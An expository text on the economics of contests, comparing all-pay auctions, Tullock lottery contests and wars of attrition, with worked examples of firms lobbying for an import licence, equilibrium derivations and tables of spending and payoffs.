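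This depends on what happens when nobody applies. If the ministry tossed a coin instead of keeping the licence, two firms would each stay out with probability 0.4 and otherwise spend between 20 and 80. They would spend 60 in total on average, and each would expect to gain 20. Both would have a reason to hold back, because a firm that stayed out could still win the licence.

Hillman and Samet also prove that risk-averse contestants spend less than V in total, however many there are. For example, two firms might compete for a prize of 100, each valuing a 50% chance of winning 100 the same as a certain 38. If their attitudes to risk do not depend on their wealth, they spend about 84 in total on average.

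### Unequal values

*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies contestants who value the prize differently. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to the stronger firm and 50 to the weaker. The weaker firm will never spend more than 50, so the stronger firm can win for certain by spending slightly more than 50. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 50. In equilibrium it is exactly 50, and the weaker firm's is zero.

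These payoffs determine how each firm randomises. Let G₁(x) and G₂(x) be the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker firm spend x or less. Each firm must be indifferent among the amounts it uses, so for x between 0 and 50

100 G₂(x) − x = 50 and 50 G₁(x) − x = 0.

Hence G₂(x) = (50 + x)/100 and G₁(x) = x/50. The stronger firm is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 50, and spends 25 on average. The weaker firm spends nothing half the time and otherwise chooses its spending in the same way as the stronger firm, so it spends 12.5 on average. Expected total spending is 37.5, and the weaker firm wins a quarter of the time. Baye and colleagues rigorously proved that no other equilibrium exists.

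Each firm's behaviour depends on the other's value in an unexpected way. If the stronger firm's value rises from 100 to 200, that firm goes on spending 25 on average. The weaker firm responds by staying out three quarters of the time instead of half. In general, for v₁ at least as large as v₂,

expected total effort = v₂(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₁).

| Values | Total, lottery contest | Total, all-pay auction | Stronger firm's payoff, lottery contest | Stronger firm's payoff, all-pay auction |
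|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 50 |
| 200 and 50 | 40 | 31.3 | 128 | 150 |

Inequality between the firms reduces spending much more sharply in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. A small effort always gives the weaker firm some chance of winning the lottery, but it wins the auction only if the stronger firm spends even less. When one firm values the licence more than about 2.4 times as much as the other, total spending is lower in the auction than in the lottery.

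The same result applies to firms with different abilities. Baye and colleagues point out that a contestant whose effort costs twice as much behaves like one who values the prize half as much.

A third firm with a lower value for the licence, say 49, never spends anything, because any bid that might beat both of the others would cost more than the chance of winning is worth. In a lottery contest it would enter, since its value is above the 33.3 that the other two spend together. Hillman and Riley use unequal values to explain why few groups compete for political influence and why they spend so little relative to the stakes. A politician who wants more lobbying may gain by excluding the strongest firm.

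When two firms share the second-highest value, Baye and colleagues again find a continuum of equilibria, and expected total spending differs among them. With values of 100, 50 and 50, it is 37.5 if one of the weaker firms always stays out and 36.2 if both follow the same strategy. The additional competitor slightly reduces total spending because the stronger firm spends less.

Baye and colleagues apply their results to a contest between producers who want a monopoly and consumers who oppose it. Suppose the monopoly would bring its owner a profit of 100 and cost consumers 150, of which 50 comes from purchases they would no longer make. The consumers' group is the stronger contestant. Against one producer, it wins two times in three, and the two sides spend a total of 83.3 on average. The producer wins the remaining third of the time, and the 50 is then lost as well, so the expected social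 loss is 100, the same as the monopoly profit. Baye and colleagues show that the loss always equals the profit if all the lobbying is wasteful, however many producers take part. Adding the profit to the full loss from forgone purchases would give 150, which is too high because the consumers sometimes win.

### When r is above 2 but finite

In most real contests the larger effort does not always win. But two equal contestants must still randomise their efforts when r is above 2, because they would lose money on average if both made the fixed effort given by Tullock's formula.

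Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that an equilibrium exists. They first allowed only whole-number efforts, because a game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. For example, if r is 3 and the prize is worth 3, each contestant spends 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and expects to gain 3/14. They then shrank the steps between permitted efforts. Payoffs jump only where both contestants spend nothing, and a theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin implies that an equilibrium still exists when any effort is allowed.

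Baye and colleagues also showed that in a symmetric equilibrium with whole-number efforts, two contestants have a combined expected gain of at most 2 units. If the prize is 100 units, they spend at least 98 on average. Their expected gain approaches zero as the units become smaller, so at every r above 2, equal contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize on average, as in the all-pay auction.

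Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended the comparison to contestants who value the prize differently and to a wider class of contest success functions. They showed that many sufficiently decisive contests have an equilibrium in which each contestant's expected payoff, average spending, chance of taking part and chance of winning are the same as in the all-pay auction. Someone who needs only these averages can use the simpler auction model without knowing the exact value of r.

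### Isolated efforts

The efforts themselves follow a very different pattern. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, studied symmetric equilibria between two equal contestants and found that they never spread their efforts over a continuous range. Instead they choose among infinitely many separate amounts, which shrink towards zero. At r = 3 and a prize of 100, each contestant behaves as follows:

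| Effort | Probability |
|---|---|
| 60.1 | 79.4% |
| 14.4 | 14.4% |
| 4.7 | 3.9% |
| 1.8 | 1.3% |
| Smaller amounts | 1.0% |

Each contestant spends 50 on average, as in the all-pay auction, but nearly two thirds of the time both spend 60.1, for a total of about 120.

The gaps arise because luck smooths the payoffs. In the all-pay auction, the chance of winning jumps when one effort overtakes another, and only a continuous spread of efforts prevents contestants from exploiting the jumps. At a finite r, a contestant's expected payoff is a smooth and even analytic function of any positive effort, which means that one can write it as a power series around each point. If an analytic function takes the same value at a cluster of points around some positive effort, it takes that value everywhere. The expected payoff can't be constant, because a very large effort is sure to lose money. The best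 efforts must therefore be separate points that can cluster only at zero.

The contestants must also use infinitely many levels of effort. Suppose there were a smallest one, y. A contestant who spends y never faces a rival who spends less, so their chance of winning, p, is never more than one half. By the first-order condition, the average value of r p(1 − p)V equals y. Since 1 − p is at least one half, the average value of pV is at most 2y/r. When r is above 2, this is less than y, so a contestant who spent y would lose money on average and would rather stay out. So for any effort the contestants use, they must sometimes use a smaller one.

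Ewerhart had to calculate the amounts numerically, since no explicit formula was available. As r rises, the efforts move closer together and the distribution becomes more like the uniform one:

| r | Largest effort | Its probability | Second-largest effort | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55.6 | 89% | 7.2 | 9% |
| 3 | 60.1 | 79% | 14.4 | 14% |
| 5 | 71.9 | 55% | 36.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 83.9 | 31% | 61.8 | 16% |

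### Why a halfhearted effort does badly

An effort that falls in one of the gaps earns less than the efforts on either side. Ewerhart calls such an effort "halfhearted". The next table shows how several efforts perform at r = 3 against a rival who follows the equilibrium.

| Own effort | Chance of beating a rival who spends 60.1 | Chance of beating a rival who spends 14.4 | Expected payoff against the rival's whole strategy |
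|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| 35 | 16% | 94% | −2.2 |
| 60.1 | 50% | 99% | 0 |
| 75 | 66% | 99% | −2.1 |

A contestant who spends 35 still usually loses to a rival who makes a serious effort, whereas spending 60.1 would give an even chance. Spending 35 does beat a rival who spends 14.4, but a contestant could do that most of the time with much less. Spending 14.4 is a less expensive way to bet that the rival will spend little.

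Neither the lottery contest nor the all-pay auction has this feature. In the two-firm lottery, payoffs fall steadily on either side of a single best effort, and in the auction between equal firms, every amount from 0 to 100 is equally good. The penalty at r = 3 is only about 2 percent of the prize, so a firm that learned only from its own wins and losses would need many contests to notice it. The gaps are therefore a less reliable guide to behaviour than the averages.

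### Unequal firms at finite r

Ewerhart's solution also extends to unequal values. With values of 100 and 50 and r = 3, the stronger firm spends half of each amount it would spend in the equal case, so it spends 30.1 with probability 0.79 and 7.2 with probability 0.14. The weaker firm stays out half the time and otherwise randomises as the stronger firm does. The stronger firm's expected payoff is 50, the weaker firm's is 0, and expected total spending is 37.5, exactly as in the all-pay auction.

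For these two firms, fixed efforts stop being an equilibrium at r = 1.38, and between that value and 2 a simpler pattern applies in which only the weaker firm randomises. At r = 1.5, the stronger firm always spends 26.5, while the weaker firm spends 16.7 with probability 0.79 and otherwise stays out. The weaker firm stays out just often enough to keep the stronger firm from spending more, and the stronger firm's spending makes the weaker firm indifferent between competing and staying out. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (Kuang and Lu, 2026) calls an equilibrium semi-pure when only one side randomises.

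### Is the equilibrium unique?

Ewerhart's description of the isolated efforts left open whether a contest could have several such equilibria, of which only some might match the all-pay auction. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gave conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and expected spending as the auction.

With two contestants, a change in the accounting helps show why the payoffs cannot vary. Suppose each firm's payoff also includes whatever its rival spends. A firm can't affect that amount, so its best responses stay the same. But the two payoffs now always add up to the value of the prize, so the game is one of pure conflict. In such a game, any equilibrium strategy of one player is also in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Kuang and Lu use this argument and show that it works for every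 positive r. It implies that two firms can't have both an equilibrium with low spending and another with high spending.

Ewerhart (2024) proved in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. The percentages for r = 3 therefore approximate the model's only prediction.

### How noisy contests can add up to a decisive one

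Kuang and Lu show that behaviour similar to that under an r above 2 can arise in politics, where luck plays a large part, even when each separate battle is only a lottery contest. In their model, two parties compete in several identical districts at once, and whichever wins more districts takes the prize. Luck in the separate districts partly cancels out, so effort affects the overall result more than it affects the result in any one district.

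With six districts and a prize of 100, two equal parties each spend 46.9 for an even chance of winning. With seven, the first-order conditions imply that each spends 54.7 for a chance worth 50, so either party would do better to quit. When spending is nearly equal, extra effort changes the odds of winning the seven-district contest as it would in a single Tullock contest with r of about 2.2. Kuang and Lu prove that with seven or more districts, the parties randomise over infinitely many isolated levels of total spending, which shrink towards zero as in Ewerhart's contest.

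## The war of attrition: winning by waiting longer

A war of attrition differs from an all-pay auction in that the winner stops paying as soon as the loser quits. Suppose the ministry will give the import licence to whichever firm is still lobbying after the other has gone home, and each firm pays 1 a day to keep its lobbyists in the capital. If the firms plan to leave after t₁ and t₂ days, and t₁ is longer, then

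first firm's payoff = V − t₂, and second firm's payoff = −t₂.

If both firms leave at the same time, the ministry tosses a coin. Both pay the smaller of the two amounts, so economists also call the game a second-price all-pay auction.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines the game more generally by two main conditions. A contestant who is going to quit would rather do so sooner than later, and at every moment each contestant would rather the other quit.

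### Chicken, the dollar auction and pre-emption

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Driving straight does harm only if both drivers do it. In a war of attrition, each side loses something every day it waits, but there is no crash, and either side can stop its losses by leaving.

Biologists study a game related to chicken called Hawk-Dove, in which Hawks fight over a resource and two Doves share it. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, notes that sharing is not always worthwhile. Suppose a bird can raise ten young in a whole territory, four in half of it and five in a poorer habitat. It does better by moving to the poorer habitat than by sharing. Two birds that will neither fight nor share need another way to settle who stays, and one way is for each to wait for the other to leave.

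In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, the highest bidder gets a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) class it as a variant of the first-price all-pay auction because the winner pays their own bid, not the loser's.

In a pre-emption game, the first to move gains an advantage, as when two firms are each deciding when to adopt a new technology. Waiting can also be profitable in itself. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) describes two retailers with stock they bought before the wholesale price rose. Each earns a margin for as long as it keeps its old price. If one raises its price, the other sells more but runs down its stock faster, and may end up with empty shelves and annoyed customers. Each retailer therefore likes waiting but can suffer from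 being last. In an ordinary war of attrition, by contrast, contestants dislike waiting and put up with it only because the last to leave wins.

### The equilibrium between equal contestants

Suppose the licence is worth 100 to both firms and they behave alike. They can't both plan to leave on day 30, because either could win for certain by staying a moment longer. The same is true of any other fixed day, so they must randomise when they leave. They will do so only if leaving now and staying a little longer are equally good.

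Let λ be the rival's quitting rate, meaning the chance per day that it leaves, given that it is still there. Staying for a short time dt costs dt and wins V with probability λ dt. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

λV = 1, or λ = 1/V.

With V at 100, each firm leaves at a rate of 1 percent a day. Because the rate is constant, the chance that a firm is willing to stay longer than t days is e^(−t/V). This is an exponential distribution with a mean of V. Against a rival who behaves in this way, every plan breaks even:

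| Planned wait in days | Chance of winning 100 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 39 |
| 100 | 63% | 63 |
| 300 | 95% | 95 |

The expected cost of a 300-day plan is only 95 because the rival usually leaves long before day 300.

Each firm is willing to stay for 100 days on average, but the fight ends when either leaves. Their combined quitting rate is 2 percent a day, so the fight lasts 50 days on average. Each firm therefore spends an average of 50 for an even chance of winning 100, and its expected gain is zero. Nalebuff and Riley consider this unsatisfactory, since a contestant would do just as well by staying out.

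### Why past costs do not matter

Suppose both firms are still competing on day 80. Each has spent 80, which it cannot recover. One more day costs 1 and brings a 1 percent chance of winning 100, exactly as on the first day. The fight will last another 50 days on average, however long it has lasted already. About 14 percent of fights go on for more than 100 days, by which time each firm has spent more than the licence is worth. Even then, staying is not a mistake, because a firm's prospects are no worse than at the start.

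The quitting rate is constant only because the daily cost and the prize are constant. If lobbying became twice as expensive after day 60, each firm would have to quit at a rate of 2 percent a day from then on to keep its rival indifferent between staying and quitting.

If everyone knows when one firm will run out of money, the fight does not last until that date. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) explains why. Suppose everyone knows that one firm has enough money for 150 days and that its rival has no such limit. From day 50 onwards, the rival would have to wait at most another 100 days for a prize of 100, so it will not leave. The poorer firm therefore has no reason to stay beyond day 50. This means the rival has to wait only 50 days from the start, so it will not leave before day 50 either. The poorer firm does best to leave at once.

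### Equilibria in which one side gives way

A firm might leave at once even if it has as much money as its rival. Suppose the rival plans to stay for at least 100 days. The firm would have to spend 100 or more to win a licence worth 100, so it can do no better than leave immediately. The rival then gets the licence for nothing and has no reason to change its plan. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the case where the firms swap roles. Levin points out that both are efficient, because neither firm wastes anything on fighting.

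Infinitely many other equilibria lie between these extremes and the symmetric one. Hendricks and colleagues found all the equilibria of the game with known values. In the two-firm example, one firm may leave at the very start with some probability q. If it stays, both firms then leave at the usual rate of 1 percent a day. If q is 0.4, the rival expects to gain 40, the firm that may leave at once still expects to gain nothing, and the fight lasts 30 days on average. Only one firm can have a positive chance of leaving at the very start, because if both did, each would prefer to wait an instant to see whether the other left.

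One objection to equilibria with certain concession is that nobody ever tests the threat behind them. Nalebuff and Riley raise it against the extreme case in which one side threatens never to give in. They argue that if the passive side unexpectedly stayed, the aggressive side would no longer want to carry out its threat. Game theorists formalize this objection by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that everyone's plan must remain a best response at every point the game could reach.

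When values are known, immediate concession can meet the requirement. Hendricks and colleagues show that if the passive firm fails to leave, both firms can switch to leaving at random. The passive firm then expects to gain nothing by staying, so it loses nothing by leaving at the start. The aggressive firm's threat is credible as long as it has reason to think its rival may still leave soon.

Biologists have a different reason to doubt complete concession. If every passive animal leaves at once, an aggressive animal never has to persist, so a mutant that would give up after a minute does just as well as an animal that would never give up. Selection therefore does not preserve the threat to persist, and the equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable.

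The symmetric equilibrium is the natural prediction when the contestants are indistinguishable, because they have no basis for deciding which one should leave. Nalebuff and Riley agree that asymmetric behaviour is impossible in a completely homogeneous population, but add that such populations are rare. If the older of two animals always stays and the younger always leaves, both avoid fighting, even if age has no effect on what the prize is worth or how long either could last. Two firms could use seniority in the trade in the same way. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore less plausible for rivals who know each other than for indistinguishable strangers.

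### When the prize is worth more to one side

Suppose, as before, that the licence is worth 100 to the stronger firm and 50 to the weaker, and that neither has any chance of leaving at the very start. The stronger firm is indifferent between staying and leaving only if the weaker one leaves at a rate of 1/100, or 1 percent a day. The stronger firm must leave at a rate of 1/50, or 2 percent a day, to keep the weaker one indifferent.

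The stronger firm therefore quits at twice the rate of the weaker firm, so the weaker firm wins two times in three. The fight lasts an average of 1/0.03, or 33.3, days. The stronger firm has a one in three chance of winning 100, and the weaker firm has a two in three chance of winning 50. Each firm's expected prize is 33.3, which equals its expected cost of fighting, so both break even on average.

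If the licence became worth 200 to the stronger firm, the weaker firm would leave at a rate of only 0.5 percent a day and would win four times in five. The stronger firm would still leave at 2 percent a day, because its behaviour depends only on its rival's value, as in the all-pay auction. Spending has no upper limit in a war of attrition, but in the all-pay auction neither firm ever spends more than 50, which forces the weaker one to stay out some of the time.

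Levin calls the result "strange" and suggests that the weaker contestant leaving at once may be more realistic. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky" and quotes a similar suggestion by Lewis Kornhauser, Ariel Rubinstein and Charles Wilson. The calculation is correct, but the firms have no positive reason to behave as it requires. A stronger firm that left at a rate of 1 percent a day instead of 2 would do no worse against the same rival, and the weaker firm would then want to leave immediately. However, the Nash condition alone does not rule out less sensible outcomes. In another equilibrium, the stronger firm leaves at once because the weaker one plans to stay for 100 days.

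### A small chance that the rival will never quit

One way to choose between these equilibria is to assume that each firm has a small probability z of being stubborn, meaning it never leaves. Levin shows that the game then has only one equilibrium.

Ordinary firms still have to keep each other indifferent, so to an outside observer the stronger firm leaves at 2 percent a day and the weaker at 1 percent. These exits can't continue forever, because eventually only stubborn firms remain. Both sides must reach that point on the same day, T. If all the ordinary versions of one firm had left by day 200, an ordinary rival would know that its opponent was stubborn and would have no reason to stay.

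The stronger firm, leaving at 2 percent a day, gets there when e^(−0.02T) = z. By then the weaker firm, leaving at half that rate, would have too many ordinary versions left. It must make up the difference by leaving at the very start with some probability q, where

(1 − q)e^(−0.01T) = z, and therefore q = 1 − √z.

| Chance that each firm is stubborn | Chance that the weaker firm leaves at once | Last day on which an ordinary firm leaves |
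|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 115 |
| 1% | 90% | 230 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 461 |

As stubbornness becomes rarer, the weaker firm becomes almost certain to leave immediately. The weaker firm usually wins when stubbornness is impossible, so allowing even a very small chance of it reverses the outcome.

However, this depends on the firms being about equally likely to be stubborn. If the weaker firm has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn and the stronger one has a 0.01 percent chance, the same method implies that the *stronger* firm leaves at once 96 percent of the time. If the licence is worth 100 to both, a firm with a 1 percent chance of being stubborn leaves at once 75 percent of the time when its rival has a 4 percent chance. Anyone who uses this method has to know how two very small, hard-to-measure probabilities compare.

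### Private costs

The contestants may also not know how much waiting costs the other side. In 1978 Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith analysed a war of attrition in which each contestant knows its own circumstances but not its rival's. Hörisch and Kirchkamp solve a version with private costs. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to both firms, and each firm's daily cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2.

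Look for an equilibrium in which both firms follow the same rule and a firm with a lower cost waits longer. Let T(c) be the day on which a firm with cost c leaves. When that day comes, rivals with costs above c have already gone, so the rival's cost must lie somewhere between 1 and c. The chance that it lies within a small distance dc of c is dc/(c − 1). Waiting for rivals in that range to leave takes |T′(c)| dc days and costs c times as much. At the moment of leaving, the cost of waiting must equal the expected gain:

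c |T′(c)| = 100 / (c − 1).

A firm with a cost of 2 always loses, so it leaves at once, and T(2) = 0. Adding up the waiting times from there gives

T(c) = 100 ln[c / (2(c − 1))].

| Daily cost | Leaves after (days) | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.75 | 15 | 25% | 1.6 |
| 1.50 | 41 | 50% | 6.8 |
| 1.25 | 92 | 75% | 16.2 |
| 1.10 | 170 | 90% | 24.2 |

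The firms no longer randomise, but the day one of them quits still looks random to its rival and to outsiders. The firm with the lower cost always wins, and every firm except the weakest possible one expects to gain something.

A long fight is now bad news for both sides, because each learns that the other's costs are low. The rival's quitting rate starts at 2 percent a day and falls towards 1 percent, so the expected time remaining rises from 31 days at the start towards 50. The game with known costs is a limiting case. If all costs lay between 1 and 1.02, each firm would leave at between 1 and 1.02 percent a day, almost exactly as in the mixed equilibrium. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, credit Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber with a proof that symmetric equilibria converge in this way. This convergence allows a more natural reading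 of the mixed equilibrium, in which firms differ in small ways that their rivals cannot see, rather than tossing coins each morning.

### Private information does not decide who gives way

The same reasoning applies if the value of the prize is private. When both firms pay 1 a day and their values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, Levin's general formula implies that a firm with value v leaves after

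−v − 100 ln(1 − v/100) days.

A firm that values the licence at 50 leaves after 19 days, and one that values it at 90 after 140.

This is only the symmetric equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley proved that a continuum of others exists, as long as each side can tell which role it has. In one, an aggressive firm that values the licence at 50 outlasts every passive rival with a value below 80, and the aggressive side wins 72 percent of the time overall. The roles need not reflect any real difference in strength. Nalebuff and Riley imagine two colours of the same bird meeting where their ranges join. If each colour aggressively defends a different level of the trees and gives way elsewhere, both spend less on fighting. Selection could then turn the two colours into very different sub-species.

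If there is a small chance that an opponent will never quit, there is again only one equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley suppose that an animal may become so enraged that it fights to the death. Refusing to quit can also be rational. As Myatt explains, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1986) studied two firms in a declining industry, either of which might have costs low enough to make a profit even if its competitor stayed. Such a firm has no reason to leave.

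Amann and Leininger obtain a single equilibrium by making the winner pay slightly more than the loser, which they consider realistic because the winner is still fully engaged when the loser gives up. The winner's payment then depends partly on its own plan, so threatening to stay for ever is no longer free. If both sides draw their values from the same distribution, only the symmetric equilibrium remains as the extra payment approaches zero.

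When the distributions differ, the result changes. Myatt studied both of these changes and a third, a distant deadline after which the prize goes to one side at random. In each case, as the change becomes negligible, the side that appears weaker leaves at once. Suppose two firms' values follow exponential distributions with averages of 100 and 50. The firm with the lower average almost always leaves immediately, although its actual value is higher a third of the time.

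If Myatt is right, contestants should invest in looking strong, and a war of attrition between visibly unequal sides does not explain why real disputes drag on. According to Myatt, though, the apparently weaker side exits instantly only when the change to the game is very small. With a larger change, it leaves quickly but not at once. Contestants who look nearly equal may still fight. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, also ask why weaker contestants do not concede immediately, and respond with a model in which winning takes a series of battles.

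There is also some dispute about when these refinements work. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) conclude that when both sides' values come from the same distribution, stubborn opponents and the modified payment rule select a single equilibrium only if the prize's possible value has an upper limit. That would rule out exponential distributions, which have no upper limit, whereas Myatt's uniqueness result allows for them. The disagreement matters less in applications, since the value of a prize such as an import licence usually has an upper limit.

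### More than two contestants

Suppose three firms want the licence, which is worth 100 to each, and a firm that leaves stops paying. If the last two firms will play the symmetric equilibrium against each other, each expects to gain nothing from that contest, so no firm will pay to be one of the last two.

The three firms fight only if the first departure determines more than that. For example, suppose everyone expects B to follow if A leaves first, C to follow if B leaves first, and A to follow if C leaves first. Each firm then wins if one particular rival leaves first, so each leaves at a rate of 1 percent a day, and the fight lasts 33 days on average. Levin gives a similar example with five contestants and two prizes. He points out that no contestant can be certain to drop out in the middle, because one who was sure to lose would do better to leave at the start.

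*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) solves the game for many firms with private values. If there is one prize and firms stop paying once they leave, all but the two firms with the highest values leave at once. More generally, when N + K firms compete for N prizes, the K − 1 firms with the lowest values leave at once and N + 1 remain.

Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, derives this from the revenue equivalence theorem. The theorem applies when risk-neutral contestants draw their values independently from the same distribution. It implies that expected total spending is the same in any contest where the highest value always wins and a contestant with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. In an ordinary ascending auction, where only the winner pays, the price rises to the second-highest value. For five firms with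 values between 0 and 100, that is 66.7 on average, so five firms in a war of attrition must also spend an average of 66.7 in total. Once only the top two remain, the theorem also applies to them, so their expected total spending is the lower of their two values, again 66.7 on average. The firms must therefore spend nothing before that point, which means the earlier stage takes no time.

A firm about to leave while two rivals remain has no chance of winning in the next moment, because both rivals would have to leave first. It would therefore rather leave slightly earlier, and so would every other firm in its position, until they all leave at the start. Strictly speaking, this is impossible, because firms know only their own values and cannot instantly discover which of them rank lowest. Klemperer accepts this and treats the result as the limit of games in which firms that leave keep paying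 a small amount.

To see how the limit works, suppose that a firm pays 1 a day while it competes and c a day from when it leaves until the whole contest ends. For three firms with values between 0 and 100, Levin's formulas give the following averages:

| Daily cost after leaving (c) | Days until the first firm leaves | Further days until the second leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 25 |
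| 0.1 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 25 |

When c is 0.5, the two firms left after the first departure take twice as long to work through the same range of values as three firms would. The first firm to leave pays half as much per day for twice as long, so it can't save money by leaving a little earlier or later.

When c is 1, a player who leaves keeps losing as much as before until the contest ends. Klemperer and Bulow give the example of firms that each promote their own technical standard and all lose money until the industry settles on one, even if they have already given up on their own. Each firm then decides at the start when to give up and keeps to that date, regardless of how many rivals it has or what they do. In Levin's example, nobody at a faculty meeting, including those who have volunteered, may leave until five people have agreed to join a committee. If volunteers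 could go home at once, most of the committee would fill immediately, and the people left would wait each other out to avoid the last place.

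## How wars of attrition and Tullock contests are related

Tullock's lottery contest and the war of attrition differ in both the winning rule and the payment rule. The all-pay auction has the winning rule of the war of attrition and the payment rule of the lottery contest, so changing one rule at a time turns one model into the other.

### Changing what the winner pays

Suppose that two firms book lobbyists in advance at 1 a day, and the licence goes to the firm that booked more days. When the loser's booking runs out, the winner sends its own lobbyists home. If the lobbying agency refunds nothing, the winner pays for its whole booking and the contest is an all-pay auction. If the agency refunds every unused day, the winner pays for only as many days as the loser, as in a war of attrition. Let s be the share of the cost of unused days that the agency keeps. A winner that booked x days against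 a rival's y then pays

y + s(x − y) = sx + (1 − s)y.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solve a broad class of two-player contests that includes this one. In these contests the larger effort wins, and each player's payoff is linear in both efforts, with different coefficients for the winner and the loser.

Let F(x) be the probability that the rival books x days or fewer, and f(x) the density, so that the rival books between x and x + dx days with probability f(x) dx. A firm that adds dx to a booking of x days gains V with that probability. The extra time costs dx if the rival has booked more, because a loser gets no refund, but only s dx if the rival has booked less. In equilibrium the firm must be indifferent, so

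V f(x) = [1 − F(x)] + sF(x) = 1 − (1 − s)F(x).

At s = 1 the density is 1/V everywhere, which is the uniform distribution of the all-pay auction. At s = 0 the equation becomes f/(1 − F) = 1/V, the constant quitting rate of the war of attrition. For values of s in between, the solution is

F(x) = [1 − e^(−(1−s)x/V)] / (1 − s),

and the largest booking is V ln(1/s)/(1 − s). For a prize of 100 this gives:

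| Share of unused days the winner pays for (s) | Largest booking | Average booking of each firm | Expected total spending | Standard deviation of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-pay auction) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 61 | 100 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 83 | 100 | 83 |
| 0 (war of attrition) | No limit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Expected total spending is 100 in every row because, as in the all-pay auction, every booking that firms make has an expected payoff of zero. A more generous refund makes firms book more days, but the winner then pays for fewer of the days it booked. The refund also makes total spending less predictable.

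In their paper on the all-pay auction, Hillman and Samet compare it with the war of attrition. They note that in both contests, contestants with the same information and the same value for the prize together spend its full value on average, regardless of their number. They suggest that an observer could tell the two apart by looking for outlays above the prize's value, which never occur in the all-pay auction. Smaller outlays are consistent with both. An outlay above the prize's value would not establish a pure war of attrition, however, because partial refunds can also lead a firm to spend that much (up to 139 when the agency refunds half).

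### When the payment rule does change the total

The total stays at V only because a firm that makes no effort loses nothing, which isn't true in some lawsuits. Baye and colleagues compare the American system, where each side pays its own legal costs, with the British and Continental systems, where the loser compensates the winner for part of its costs. Suppose two firms go to court over the licence, the side that spends more wins, and the loser must also pay half of the winner's costs. The same method gives average spending of 100 per firm, or 200 in total, and an expected loss of 50 each. Giving up wouldn't avoid this loss, because the firm would then owe half of its rival's costs, which is also 50 on average.

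They also consider the "Quayle" system, in which the loser reimburses the winner, but only up to the amount the loser spent. A side that spends nothing owes nothing, and expected total spending falls back to 100. Shifting costs to the loser therefore raises spending above the value of the prize only if the loser may have to reimburse more than it spent.

The unit of measurement also matters when costs are not proportional to effort. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, works out the case of quadratic costs. Suppose that d days of lobbying cost d²/100, so that 100 days cost 100. Two equal firms lobby for an average total of 133 days in the all-pay auction and 125 in the war of attrition. The average total cost is 100 in both cases, because both firms expect to gain nothing under either rule. The war of attrition produces fewer days for the same cost because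 firms sometimes continue past day 100, when each extra day is very expensive.

### Unequal firms and a sudden jump

When two firms value the prize at 100 and 50, expected total spending is 37.5 in the all-pay auction and 66.7 in the war of attrition if neither firm concedes at the start. In an ordinary ascending auction, where only the winner pays, the stronger firm would pay 50. Vartiainen proves that whenever two contestants with proportional costs are unequal, the war of attrition raises the most, followed by the ordinary auction and then the all-pay auction.

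Total spending falls towards zero as the refund becomes more generous, rather than rising gradually from 37.5 to 66.7. Solving each firm's indifference condition separately shows that the weaker firm stays out with probability 1/(1 + √s).

| s | Chance that the weaker firm stays out | Chance that the weaker firm wins | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 19% | 24.1 |
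| 0.01 | 91% | 6% | 6.2 |
| 0 | Depends on the equilibrium | Depends on the equilibrium | From 0 to 66.7 |

When winners get a full refund for their unused days, there are infinitely many equilibria, and the figure of 66.7 comes from the most wasteful of them. Vartiainen's ranking is correct for that equilibrium. But when winners pay for even 1 percent of their unused days, there is only one equilibrium, and the firms hardly fight. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to contests in which the winner bears even a small part of the cost of its unused days.

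Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, show that adding a small preparation cost to a war of attrition is enough to leave a single equilibrium, if the cost rises with how long a firm plans to compete. A company entering a price war, for instance, may have to build up stock or pay for a line of credit. No firm then plans to stay for ever, because the preparation would cost more than the prize is worth.

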